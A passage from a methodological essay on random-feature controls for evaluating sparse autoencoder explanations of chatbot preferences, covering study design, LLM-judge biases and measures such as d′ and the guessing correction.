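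Specificity matters more. In a set of advice conversations, the description "gives advice" fits nearly every reply, while "recommends a fixed time to get up" fits very few. Researchers can measure specificity by asking a separate group of people, or a language model, to mark which descriptions are true of a sample of replies. They can then pair each real feature with a random one whose description is true about equally often.

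Differences in tone between the real and random features are easy to overlook. If flattering descriptions have an advantage, and the real features are mostly admirable while the random ones mostly aren't, people's wish to look sensible will account for some of the gap between the two sets.

The random features should also be about as common in the data as the real ones, and a simple draw doesn't achieve this. Suppose a dictionary has 32 features, four are active on each pair, and researchers draw four random ones from the 28 that are inactive. In data from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies, Movva and colleagues found Markdown-style formatting in 45% of pairs. A feature that common would appear as a real feature in 45 of every 100 pairs and as a random one in about 8, a seventh of the remaining 55. A feature active on 9% of pairs would appear as a real feature in 9 of every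 100 and as a random one in 13.

Common features therefore end up mostly in the real set and rare ones mostly in the random set. Descriptions of common features are true of more replies, so people accept them more often. A method that ignored the replies but picked common features more often than rare ones would still produce a gap in acceptance between the two sets.

To correct for this, researchers can select each inactive feature with probability proportional to how often it is active in the data. They can also shuffle the real features among the items, so that each feature appears equally often in both sets. But a feature that is active on 45% of pairs will often land on another pair where it is active. Researchers have to redraw these cases, which slightly upsets the balance.

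Annotators or judges should see the same number of real and random features. If each random description has a 20% chance of matching an annotator's written reason, and matches are independent, the probability that at least one of four matches is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A comparison of four real features with one random feature would therefore show a gap of 39 percentage points even if real features matched no more often than random ones. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing four real features with four random ones.

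Random features can be matched too closely to the real one. If they are all almost the same as it, annotators have to make much finer distinctions, and a small gap between the results for real and random features no longer means that annotators would accept any explanation.

### How to ask the question

A yes/no question is the only common format that directly measures how often people accept a feature. But people's tendency to agree (acquiescence) can inflate that rate, and the format forces them to treat a description that fits slightly the same as one that fits perfectly.

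A rating scale lets people express differences of degree. But one person's 60 may be another's 80, and people who tend to agree can just as easily tend to give high scores. Researchers who use ratings need random features as much as those who ask yes/no questions, because a scale has no obvious point that means "this explains nothing".

Researchers can instead show the annotator the real and the random feature side by side and ask which one better explains her choice. She can't say yes to both, so a general tendency to say yes has no effect. She may still tend to pick the option on the left, but if the researchers randomise the positions, this adds noise rather than bias.

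What this format loses is the level of acceptance. Suppose that the annotator picks the feature that fits if only one does, and guesses if both or neither do. Then:

share of choices that go to the real feature = 50% + half of the real-random gap

If a participant would accept 80% of real features and 30% of random ones, she picks the real feature in a forced choice 75% of the time. She would get the same 75% if she accepted 55% of real features and 5% of random ones, even though she then thinks that nearly half of the real features explain nothing. People don't always guess when both features fit, because one may fit better, so a forced choice can also reveal differences that a yes/no question would miss. Some researchers may want to add a "neither" option, which recovers part of the lost information.

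The same loss affects comparisons between real methods. Barua and colleagues replaced the semi-random explanations from an earlier study of the same image sets with explanations from GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's explanations to those of ECII, an older logic-based program, 63% of the time. This result ranks the two methods, but it doesn't show how many of GPT-4's explanations people would have accepted if they could have rejected both.

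Belief bias also remains in a forced choice, because an annotator can still pick the more believable of the two reasons, regardless of which feature the method chose.

### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, people try to find the one item that doesn't belong with the others. The format goes back to a 2009 study of topic models by Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In the study's word intrusion task, people saw some of the most probable words in a topic and one word from elsewhere. Among "bread", "butter", "cheese" and "milk", the word "parliament" is easy to spot, but if the topic's words are unrelated, nothing stands out. The researchers chose intruders that were common in another topic, so that people couldn't find them by looking for a rare word. Matching real and random features by how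 common they are is the same precaution.

*Dark & Stormy* (Govindarajan and Biester, 2025) adapted the task to sentences from a contest for deliberately terrible opening lines of novels. GPT-4.1 had labelled the sentences with eight literary devices, such as irony and simile. For each question, a student saw one device, its description and five sentences, four of which had that label, and picked the one that didn't. Six students each answered 16 of the 48 questions, so each question got two answers. They were right 57% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance, and individual scores ranged from 7 to 12 out of 16.

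This is good evidence that the labels mean something, but it is harder to tell how many are correct. A student might miss the intruder because GPT-4.1 had labelled a sentence wrongly or because the sentences were long and convoluted. The instructions were to pick one sentence even if all five seemed to fit or several didn't, so we can't use the answers to tell these cases apart.

The intruder here is a sentence, while in a random-feature control it would be a feature. Keeping the description fixed and changing the text has an advantage, because a vague or flattering description is equally vague or flattering for all five sentences. If the description fits all five, people can't find the intruder and the score falls to about 20%. But the test shows only that people can recognise the property in a text, not that the property was anyone's reason for preferring that text.

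Researchers who want to test an annotator's reasons can reverse the task. They show her one pair of replies with four active features and one random feature, and ask which of the five had nothing to do with her choice. Guessing again gives 20%. She might identify the random feature without thinking about the replies, for example because four descriptions concern tone and the fifth concerns recipes. The researchers can check this by giving the five descriptions to other people without the replies. If these people do much better than 20%, the descriptions alone reveal which feature is random.

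### What annotators know and in what order they see things

Annotators shouldn't be able to tell which features are random except by judging whether they fit. In its test with human annotators, *SAEExplainer* hid the method names, the feature and question IDs, and the correct answers. It also randomised the order of the features, the questions and the two texts in each question. Anyone who later codes written answers shouldn't see the hidden information either.

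How much to tell annotators about the control is less obvious. Annotators who expect every description to come from a working method may give each one the benefit of the doubt, but telling them that half are fake may make them suspicious of the real ones too. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that some descriptions will fit and others won't, without saying how many.

Language-model judges need extra precautions. Lukassen and colleagues list several known biases, including preferences for options in certain positions, for longer texts and for text from the judge's own model family. Randomizing positions and matching lengths help with the first two. The third should matter little if one model wrote both the real and the random descriptions, but it could distort a comparison with human-written descriptions.

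The random features should appear throughout the study. If they all come at the end, as they did for the fraud analysts, researchers can't fully separate the effect of the features from the effects of practice and fatigue.

The designer must also decide whether each annotator sees both real and random features. If she does, her tendency to say yes affects both rates, so differences between people add less noise to the gap between them. But she can also compare the features with one another. After a random feature such as "discusses the rules of cricket", even a mediocre real feature may look good, and the gap may be larger than if separate groups had judged the two kinds. Dinu and colleagues used separate groups, so each participant saw charts from only one source. This requires more people, but it gives a better baseline for an ordinary study in which annotators see only real features.

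If the same annotators judge both real and random features, they shouldn't judge the same pair of replies twice. An annotator who has just said she chose reply A for its concrete steps may reject whatever feature she sees next, because she has already given her reason. The researchers can prepare two versions of the study and show each annotator only one. The first version shows the real feature for half of the pairs and a random feature for the rest, and the second does the reverse, so every pair contributes to both rates.

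The share of random items affects both the precision of the results and how participants behave. Suppose researchers can collect 200 independent judgements, and the true acceptance rates are 80% for real items and 30% for random ones. With 100 judgements of each kind, the standard error of the gap (roughly the typical size of a chance error) is about 6 percentage points. With 180 judgements of real items and 20 of random ones, it is nearly 11. An equal split is therefore close to ideal for precision. People may also get into the habit of accepting items if only one in ten is random. Two studies with different shares of random items may find different gaps for this reason alone, so researchers should report the share.

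### Positive controls and catch trials

A small gap can mean that the method picks bad features or that the annotators didn't understand the question. Researchers can help distinguish the two with a positive control, which is an item whose explanation they already know is right. It shows how often annotators accept a correct explanation under the conditions of the study. If they accept only 60% of the positive controls, a rate of 55% for the method's features is nearly as good as it could be.

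To study preferences, researchers could copy a reply and add emojis to the copy, changing nothing else. An annotator who prefers one of the two must prefer it because of the emojis, unless she chose at random. To study a model's behaviour, researchers can train a model to follow a rule they chose, as González and colleagues did with a silly rule.

Explanations written by people are a weaker kind of positive control, because they show what other people find convincing, which may not be correct. Barua and colleagues built lists from the answers of three people who had looked at the images. Each list started with concepts that all three had mentioned, then those that two had mentioned, with any remaining places filled at random from the other suggestions. Participants preferred these lists to ECII's 83% of the time and to GPT-4's 69% of the time. They evidently could have strong preferences,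 so the closer result between GPT-4 and ECII probably isn't just due to careless answers.

Catch trials are meant to identify careless annotators. Barua and colleagues used their lists of random words for this purpose and excluded everyone who chose the random list in more than one of five trials. The rule is fairly lenient, since someone who guesses every time has a 6/32 probability, or about 19%, of making at most one mistake and avoiding exclusion.

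A catch trial and a random-feature control can look identical on the screen, but researchers have to treat the answers differently. They use catch trials to decide whose answers to keep, so a catch trial should be easy enough that any mistake is a sign of inattention. They use random-feature controls to measure mistakes by attentive people. If they exclude annotators for accepting random features, they artificially lower the acceptance rate for those features, and the gap between that rate and the rate for real features becomes almost meaningless. Catch trials therefore need separate items that don't count towards either rate.

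### A short protocol

The following version suits a study in which annotators say yes or no to one feature per item. The numbers are only a rough guide.

1. Write down the claim, for example that people accept the method's features as reasons for their own choices more often than comparable features from the same dictionary.
2. Collect about 200 items and record the feature that the method picks for each one.
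3. Shuffle these features among the items. Redraw any that are active on their new item or that mean nearly the same as its real feature, but keep those that merely happen to fit.
4. Compare the real and random sets for length, specificity, tone and how often each feature appears. Fix any clear differences before anyone starts to annotate.
5. Add about 20 positive controls and five catch trials.
6. Make two versions, so that each item appears with its real feature in one and its random feature in the other. Give each annotator one version in a new random order.
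7. Hide the source of every feature, and tell annotators only that some descriptions will fit and others won't.
8. Decide in advance how many failed catch trials lead to exclusion, and ignore the answers to random features when applying the rule.
9. Report the acceptance rates for real features, random features and positive controls separately, together with the share of random items and the number of people excluded.

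## How large is the gap between real and random features in practice?

Few studies have measured the gap, and their results range from a little over 20 percentage points to more than 90. One reason for the small number of studies is that a popular test of descriptions of artificial neurons has no random condition. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a test in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, ask whether the description fits them, and score it by the share that fit. If a neuron responds only to dogs, "animals" scores as well as "dogs", because nobody checks whether the description also fits inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

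For chatbot preferences, the most informative measurement comes from Movva and colleagues, who compared features with annotators' own written reasons and found a gap of 27 points.

### Four features and a written reason

Movva and colleagues tried lists of 16 to 128 features and settled on 32 per dataset, because longer lists were more repetitive and didn't predict people's choices any better. The autoencoder keeps an average of four values per pair of replies, and the sign of each value shows which reply has more of the corresponding feature.

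The researchers ran the test on Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators talked to a chatbot and chose their favorite of four replies to each message. A single language model wrote all four replies under instructions to express diverse values. The replies therefore differ more in what they recommend than in style, and the features include "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options" and "focuses on luxury and exclusivity". Some annotators also wrote down the reasons for their choices, but the researchers didn't use these to train the autoencoder or describe its features.

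GPT-5 judged 5,000 pairs. For each pair, it received the annotator's reason and the descriptions of the four active features, then listed any features that the annotator had also mentioned as relevant. It was told to leave out features that matched the reason only loosely.

At least one of the four active features matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. With 5,000 pairs, chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

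The paper's appendix gives examples for the most active feature on a pair. In one match, the annotator liked "helpful and practical tips for booking a flight to the Italian Riviera", and the feature was "directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions". In another, the annotator found a bike route easier to read as a list, and the feature was about itemized lists. A third match took more interpretation. The annotator preferred a reply that recommended different levels of language skill for different jobs and called another reply "too strict". GPT-5 matched this to a feature about answers that depend on circumstances.

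The non-matches are just as useful for understanding the judge. One annotator chose a plot outline because it was the most structured, but the feature was about time management. The feature was true of the reply, which gave a number of minutes for each part of the story, but the annotator hadn't mentioned time. Another annotator liked the idea that change should be part of how we think about beliefs. GPT-5 rejected the feature "advocates open communication & mindset shifts", though a more generous judge could easily have accepted it. In the main test, such a pair could still count as a match if one of the other three features fitted.

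GPT-5 also had instructions to ignore direction. If the feature is "does not discuss AI" and the annotator praises the discussion of AI, this counts as a match because AI mattered to the annotator either way. The rule is sensible because each description covers only one direction of a feature that can be positive or negative. With this rule, though, a match shows only that the annotator mentioned the property, not that she preferred the reply the feature would favour. It also doesn't show that the property caused her choice, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge.

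### What the random features measured

The annotators never saw the features, so they couldn't have accepted a description out of politeness or because it sounded flattering. The 33.3% therefore measures how lenient GPT-5 was as a judge and how broad the descriptions were, not how readily people accept explanations.

It's hard to separate leniency from breadth, but the examples suggest that GPT-5 was fairly strict. It also had four random descriptions in which to find a match, so if matches are independent, the 33.3% rate corresponds to only about 10% for each description.

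Some features matched far more often than others, from 32 reasons for the least successful to 866 for the most successful. We can estimate rough match rates if we assume that these counts include only pairs on which the feature was active. No feature in this dataset is active on more than 27% of the 5,000 pairs, or about 1,350, so the most successful one matched at least 64% of the time. The rarest features are active on about 7% of pairs, so the least successful one matched at most 9% of the time. The overall rate of 60.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular feature matched.

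The judge can be right to match a random feature to an annotator's reason. The annotator compared four replies, but the features describe the difference between only two of them. She may have said she preferred a reply because it was practical, when it was more practical than the two replies outside the pair but only as practical as the other reply in it. The feature for practical advice would then be inactive on the pair, but it would still correctly match her reason.

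Near-duplicate features in the dictionary have a similar effect. Of the 32 features for Community Alignment, the researchers counted 24 as distinct and well described. One feature is "uses narrative prose, not lists" and another is "provides unstructured narrative prose without an outline or letter template". If the first is active and the second is among the random features, a reason that mentions lists could match both. Such matches raise the random rate and make the gap too small.

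The surplus of common features in the real set has the opposite effect. The feature for direct, practical suggestions is active on 24% of pairs, but if the researchers drew inactive features with equal probability, it would appear as a random feature on only about 11%. Another feature, which contrasts cultural or spiritual reflections with practical details, is active on 27% and would appear as a random feature on about 10%. Both concern practicality, which annotators probably mention often.

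A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose these two features, and a third about actionable steps that is active on 15% of pairs, each match 40% of all reasons, while every other feature matches 7%, and that these rates are the same whether or not a feature is active. The real features would still match about 40% of the time and the random ones about 33%, a gap of 7 points that has nothing to do with picking the right features for a pair. I invented the match rates, although they roughly reproduce the random rate in the study. If annotators wrote about practicality even more often, the imbalance would explain more of the gap. It seems unlikely to explain all 27 points, but I wouldn't treat 27 as precise to within a few points.

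The choice of dataset may also have raised the match rate. In Community Alignment, 31 of the 32 descriptions passed the researchers' check against the feature's values, compared with 16 for PKU, a safety dataset. Features with less reliable descriptions would probably match people's reasons less often. But many of the written reasons are short or vague, and no feature can match a reason that only calls a reply the best. Without a positive control, it's unclear how far 60.4% is from the rate a perfect set of features could achieve.

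### Do language models say yes too easily?

Because the size of the gap depends so much on the judge, it would help to know whether language models are generally too agreeable, but the evidence is mixed.

Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o, on questions about legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. A model with the human tendency to say yes should choose "valid" more often in the yes/no version than in the neutral one.

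In English, the opposite happened. GPT-4o chose the second option, the equivalent of "void", for 37% of the 3,394 neutral questions, but answered "no" to 63% of the yes/no versions. Across the five models, the number of negative answers was between 31% and 203% higher for the yes/no versions. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but the counts for the "Do you disagree?" questions suggest that they seem to lean towards rejecting the statement instead. In these questions, "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent it would have answered "no" equally often, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "yes", meaning that they disagreed, more often than their neutral answers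 implied. Both interpretations predict too many rejections when a model is asked an ordinary question about whether a feature fits.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite bias in language models used as evaluators. They recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. Because they accepted over three quarters of the invalid outputs, the gap in acceptance rates between valid and invalid outputs was less than 25 points. The 96% figure alone would therefore overstate how well the evaluators could tell the two apart.

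GPT-5, the judge in the preference study, can't have been that lenient. If it had accepted each random description three quarters of the time, at least one of four would have matched in more than 99% of cases, but the actual figure was 33.3%. The task format may have made GPT-5 less likely to approve something, since it could return an empty list and had instructions to put precision first.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models are strongly biased toward answering yes and others toward answering no. It therefore calculates a model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, then uses the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Reporting separate acceptance rates for real and random features serves much the same purpose, since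 a high rate for both shows that the judge accepts everything.

Random features can't show whether the judge matches reasons the way people would. To check that, people have to repeat some of the judge's work. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three people did this kind of check for 30 features. Each made 450 predictions about whether a feature would be active, and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as people 97.3% of the time. The scores derived from their predictions had a correlation of 0.74, which is good but less impressive. A match rate can be very high just because features are inactive on most of the texts and everyone predicts "inactive". Predicting activity is also a different task from matching a feature to someone's reason, so the result offers only limited reassurance about the preference study.

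Adding more language models as judges adds less evidence than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate frontier models had a correlation of 0.56, and these models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This was true even of models from different companies. If GPT-5 accepts a vague description, another leading model may well accept it for the same reason. Having people who don't know which features are random check a few hundred matches would be more convincing than adding judgments from several more models.

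### The expert ratings had no random features

The three experts called all 47 features interpretable and 41 of them (87%) helpful, but they didn't judge individual choices, so these percentages are not comparable with 60.4%.

Random descriptions from the same dictionary are just as clear as the real ones, so a control for interpretability would have needed deliberately unclear descriptions. GPT-5 also had instructions to write concise, objective descriptions and to avoid vague ones like "is helpful", so a perfect score is reassuring but not very surprising.

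Random features would have made a good control for helpfulness, which depended partly on whether the experts would explore a feature further. The researchers already had suitable ones. They had chosen the 47 features from those that best predicted people's choices in five datasets. In LMArena, only 7 of the 22 features with reliable descriptions were significantly related to people's choices when tested individually. The other 15 included "offers options and meta-analysis instead of a single polished output", which made no measurable difference to how often a reply won.

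Even a sensible expert can misunderstand a feature from its description. In Community Alignment, emphasis on sustainability lowered a reply's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found people who had asked for stylish formal outfits or help with building a website and received advice about environmental impact. The researchers think annotators disliked these replies because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. An expert who saw only the description could reasonably rate the feature as worth exploring, but wrongly conclude that annotators didn't care about the environment.

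The expert check therefore supports the claim that researchers can read the descriptions and find many of them interesting, but it had no control. The match rates, which were compared with a control, support the more specific claim that the features active on a pair are related to the reason a particular person gave for her choice.

### Texts written for another feature

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did use a random control with human annotators, and found a much larger gap. To measure how reliably a feature responds to texts similar to those known to activate it, they had a language model write new texts modeled on activating examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them.

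If the feature stays inactive on a new text, the feature may be unreliable, or the language model may have written a text that isn't really similar. To find out which, the researchers showed annotators several texts that activated a feature, together with one new text. Without knowing where the new text came from, the annotators rated it as "indistinguishable" from the others, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

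Of the 102 items, 62 contained a test text that the language model had written for the feature but that had failed to activate it. Another 24 contained a different text that did activate the feature, and the remaining 16 contained a text written for a random other feature.

Annotators rated 83% of the true examples as indistinguishable and 96% as at least closely related. They rated 79% of the test texts as indistinguishable and one of the 62 as unrelated. They rated all 16 texts for random features as weakly related or unrelated. If we count "indistinguishable" and "closely related" as acceptance, the gap between the true examples and the random-feature texts is 96 points.

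This is convincing evidence that the annotators weren't just calling everything similar, so their high ratings for the test texts support the researchers' conclusion that the features, not the texts, were at fault. The exact size of the gap is less certain. With only 16 random texts, a true acceptance rate of 17% would still produce no acceptances about one time in 20. One of the paper's authors was also an annotator. The annotators didn't know which group a text belonged to, but an author would know that the groups existed and what to expect from them.

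The task was also easy. The researchers used only features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, and sparse autoencoders of this kind can have from thousands to a million features. A feature drawn at random from such a set will usually concern a different subject. One of the paper's examples is a feature for watermelons, and people are unlikely to confuse a text about watermelons with one about contract law. In the preference study, by contrast, all 32 features described differences between chatbot replies to similar requests, so a random one was much more likely to fit.

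The annotators compared texts with other texts and never read a description of the feature. The result therefore shows that people can recognise what a feature's examples have in common, but not how often they would accept a wrong description of those examples.

The study's main finding is further evidence that a feature can fit a text without being active on it. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts written to resemble their examples, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The autoencoders in the preference study are much smaller and work on differences between replies, so these figures don't apply to them directly.

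### When people judge both kinds

It is hard to find a published study in which annotators accept or reject a method's features without knowing that some are random. Several studies come close, but in each, people judged something slightly different.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used a random control inside the language model Minerva-7B. They gave it prompts that contained a falsehood and selected 25 cases in which it repeated the falsehood although the correct answer was detectable in its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. They then removed the direction in that state associated with the false word, and the model gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. When they removed a random direction instead, it gave the correct answer in none. Two annotators checked the answers without knowing which condition they came from. The 44-point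 gap measures only the direction's effect on the model. Judging answers to factual questions also leaves much less room for generosity than judging whether an explanation fits.

In the two-text test in *SAEExplainer*, people used a description to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature, which is harder than telling a text about watermelons from one about contract law. They chose correctly 87% of the time with the paper's own descriptions, but only 63% with those from another method, Activation Oracles. If people guess whenever a description fits both texts or neither, these scores correspond to gaps of 75 and 27 percentage points between how often a description fits the active text and how often it fits the inactive one. The gap evidently depends heavily on the quality of the descriptions, even when the task is the same.

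*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) has the closest design. It tests whether language models can find out how a user would like something explained. For each task, a language model first decides which attributes of an explanation are relevant. For a physics problem, these may include visualization and analogies but not ethical context. To check these decisions, three annotators each made 400 judgments, covering 20 attributes in each of 20 scenarios. The model had classified ten of the attributes in each scenario as relevant and ten as irrelevant.

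Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 61.5% against the annotators' majority vote. This is presumably the accuracy of the model's classifications, because three people who answer yes or no will agree with their own majority at least two thirds of the time on average. Since there were equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant attributes, an accuracy of 50% would mean no gap, and each additional point of accuracy adds two points to the gap, so 61.5% corresponds to a gap of 23 points. The accuracy would be the same whether the majority accepted 70% of the relevant attributes and 47% of the irrelevant ones, or 40% and 17%.

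This is a small gap for people who could compare both kinds of attribute directly. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so the question was probably difficult. Almost any explanation might benefit from an analogy or less jargon, which makes such attributes hard to dismiss as irrelevant. The model had chosen the irrelevant attributes because they seemed not to matter, so they should have been easier to reject than random ones. With a random control, the gap would probably have been even smaller.

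## How should the gap be calculated and read?

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the two rates. Researchers can also use a ratio, an odds ratio, a correction for guessing or d′ (d-prime), and these sometimes rank the same results differently. For the chatbot preferences that Movva and colleagues studied, at least one feature matched the annotator's written reason in 60.4% of cases with real features and 33.3% with random ones. Those two rates give the following values.

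| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 60.4 − 33.3 | 27.1 points |
| Ratio | 60.4 ÷ 33.3 | 1.81 |
| Odds ratio | (60.4 ÷ 39.6) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 66.7) | about 3.1 |
| Guessing correction | (0.604 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) | about 0.41 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.264 − (−0.432) | about 0.70 |

The difference is easiest to interpret. For every 100 pairs of replies, the real features match about 27 more reasons than random features do.

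The ratio depends on whether researchers count matches or failures to match. Real features match 1.81 times as often as random ones, but random features fail to match only 1.68 times as often as real ones. The ratio can also make a tiny effect look large. If annotators accepted only 2% of real features and 1% of random ones, the ratio would be 2, which is higher than 1.81.

The odds ratio doesn't have this second problem. Odds are the number of acceptances per rejection, and the odds ratio has the same size whether researchers count acceptances or rejections. But people often misread it. An odds ratio of 3.1 doesn't mean that real features match three times as often.

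Readers can calculate all of these from the two rates, but they can't recover either rate from any one of them. An odds ratio of 3.1, for example, could come from rates of 60% and 33%, or of 14% and 5%. Papers should therefore always report both rates.

### What the guessing correction assumes

The guessing correction comes from a simple model. Suppose an annotator recognises a share r of the real features as right. She guesses on the rest, and says yes to them as often as she says yes to random features. Then, if H is the acceptance rate for real features and F is the rate for random ones:

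H = r + (1 − r) × F

Solving for r gives (H − F) ÷ (1 − F), or about 0.41 for the preference study. On this model, the judge recognised a real match in 41% of cases and got the other 19 percentage points by guessing.

Under the model, every acceptance is either recognition or a guess at the random rate. This is doubtful for features. An annotator who accepts the random feature "has a friendly tone" may have read the reply and correctly seen that it is friendly, rather than guessed. The model also doesn't allow for real features that people find hard to believe. If annotators accept a surprising real feature 20% of the time and random ones 33.3% of the time, r is −0.20, even though a share can't be negative.

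The plain difference, H − F, also assumes a model of guessing. *What Is the Effect of Basic Emotions on Directed Forgetting?*, a study of memory for pictures, uses H − F to measure how well people tell old pictures from new ones, and F ÷ (1 − (H − F)) as a separate index of bias. These formulas fit a model in which people recognise new items as new as often as they recognise old items as old, and guess on the rest. For the preference study, this would mean that the judge recognised 27% of the real sets and 27% of the random sets, then said yes to 46% of the rest.

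So the same data imply 41% recognition under one model and 27% under the other, and the two measured rates aren't enough to tell which model is right. The difference between those measured rates is still meaningful even if both models are wrong.

The correction also treats 100% as the best possible result, although some written reasons are too vague for any feature to match. Suppose features known to be right matched only 80% of reasons. The real features would then have covered 58% of the distance from the random rate to that maximum (27.1 of 46.7 points).

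### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it can apply in any area of psychology where people must distinguish two types of stimuli. Here the two types are real and random features, so accepting a real feature is a hit and accepting a random one is a false alarm.

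The theory assumes that each description gives the annotator a stronger or weaker impression that it fits. Real features give stronger impressions on average, but some random features seem to fit better than some real ones. The annotator says yes whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. An annotator with a low criterion accepts many descriptions of both real and random features.

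If the impressions follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of real and random features, and is 0 if annotators can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who readily says yes, positive for someone reluctant to say yes, and 0 for someone with no leaning. In the preference study d′ is about 0.70 and c is about 0.08, so the judge had almost no leaning when it assessed four features at a time.

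Three invented annotators show why this matters.

| Annotator | Real accepted | Random accepted | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Carla | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Ana and Ben both accept 80% of the features the method picks, but Ben also accepts most random features, and his sensitivity is about a third of Ana's. Without random features in the study, the two would look like equally good evidence for the method. Carla can tell real features from random ones about as well as Ana can, but she accepts the fewest of the method's picks because her criterion is stricter: she demands a better fit before she says yes. The difference between the acceptance rates for real and random features partly depends on this criterion, so it ranks Carla clearly below Ana.

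The two measures often agree. *BRAND*, a database on how people remember and feel about brands, reports both for its recognition tests, and they correlated at 0.98 for brand names and 0.97 for logos. The measures are more likely to disagree when researchers compare groups that differ in how readily they say yes, such as paid annotators and a strict language model.

One study shows how this can affect a conclusion. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked 354 people to judge answers that a question-answering system had highlighted in a passage. Half of the 100 answers were wrong. The participants knew the system was wrong about half the time, yet they marked roughly 71% of its answers as correct.

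One group saw only the highlighted answer, and accepted 90.4% of the right answers and about 55% of the wrong ones. A second group also saw the sentence that contained the answer highlighted, and accepted 92.4% of the right answers and 52.9% of the wrong ones. A third group saw a fuller explanation, which also marked the phrases in the question and the passage that referred to the same thing, and accepted 90.6% and 50.3%. The fuller explanation did slightly better than the highlighted sentence on the difference between the two rates (40.3 points against 39.5), but slightly worse on d′ (1.31 against 1.36). Neither result is strong enough to show which explanation is better, but a paper that reported only one of the measures could easily give the impression that it had shown this.

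### Problems with d′

Sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated if annotators accept no random features, because z(F) is then minus infinity. This happened in the study by Tian and colleagues, where annotators rated none of the 16 texts written for other features as closely related to the examples.

A common solution is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5 ÷ (N + 1) and a rate of 1 with (N + 0.5) ÷ (N + 1), where N is the number of items. *The influence of information generation on destination memory* describes this adjustment but gives 1.5 ÷ (N + 1) for a rate of 1. That must be an error, because it would turn a perfect score on 100 items into 1.5%.

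With 16 random texts, the adjusted rate is 2.9%, and d′ for the feature-sensitivity study is about 3.6. If annotators had rejected all of 160 random texts, d′ would have been about 4.5. At the extremes, d′ largely reflects how many random items the researchers used, so reporting "0 of 16" is more informative.

The assumption of equal spread is also questionable. Real features probably vary more than random ones in how well they seem to fit, because a method picks some excellent features and some poor ones. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) use simulations to argue that memory researchers should give up both d′ and the plain difference (which they call corrected recognition). They worry about studies that find a memory impairment in patients who remember as well as anyone else and differ only in how readily they call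 an item old.

Their preferred measure, dₐ, allows the spreads to differ:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

In this formula, s is the spread for random features divided by the spread for real ones. If s is 0.8 in the preference study, dₐ is 0.67, close to the d′ of 0.70. The correction matters more when the criterion is far from neutral. Researchers can't estimate s from a single pair of rates, so they need confidence ratings, for example on a six-point scale from "definitely doesn't fit" to "definitely fits", which let them calculate H and F at several thresholds. This makes such ratings worth collecting in studies that compare groups of annotators. The two rates and their difference are enough to assess whether a method beats a random draw.

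A more basic difference from memory research is that the experimenter in a memory test knows which words were on the list, whereas "real" in a feature study means only that the method picked the feature. When an annotator rejects a real feature, it counts as a miss, but the annotator may be right and the method wrong. A low d′ can therefore result from errors by either the annotator or the method.

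### When annotators see several features at once

The rates of 60.4% and 33.3% are for at least one match among four features. If each feature matches independently with probability p, the rate for the set is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

A rate of 33.3% for the set implies 9.6% for each random feature, and 60.4% implies 20.7% for each real one. With the same features and the same judge, moving from sets to single features shrinks the difference from 27 points to 11, raises the ratio from 1.81 to 2.15, and lowers d′ from 0.70 to about 0.49.

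The same per-feature rates would produce very different gaps in studies that show different numbers of features.

| Features shown | Real: at least one match | Random: at least one match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 9.6% | 11 points |
| 2 | 37% | 18% | 19 points |
| 4 | 60.4% | 33.3% | 27 points |
| 6 | 75% | 46% | 30 points |
| 16 | 98% | 80% | 17 points |

As the number of features shown per item increases, the gap first grows because the method has more chances to be right, then shrinks once nearly every random set contains a match. A study with six features per item would therefore report almost three times the gap of a study with one, using the same method. Gaps are comparable only between studies that show the same number of features per item.

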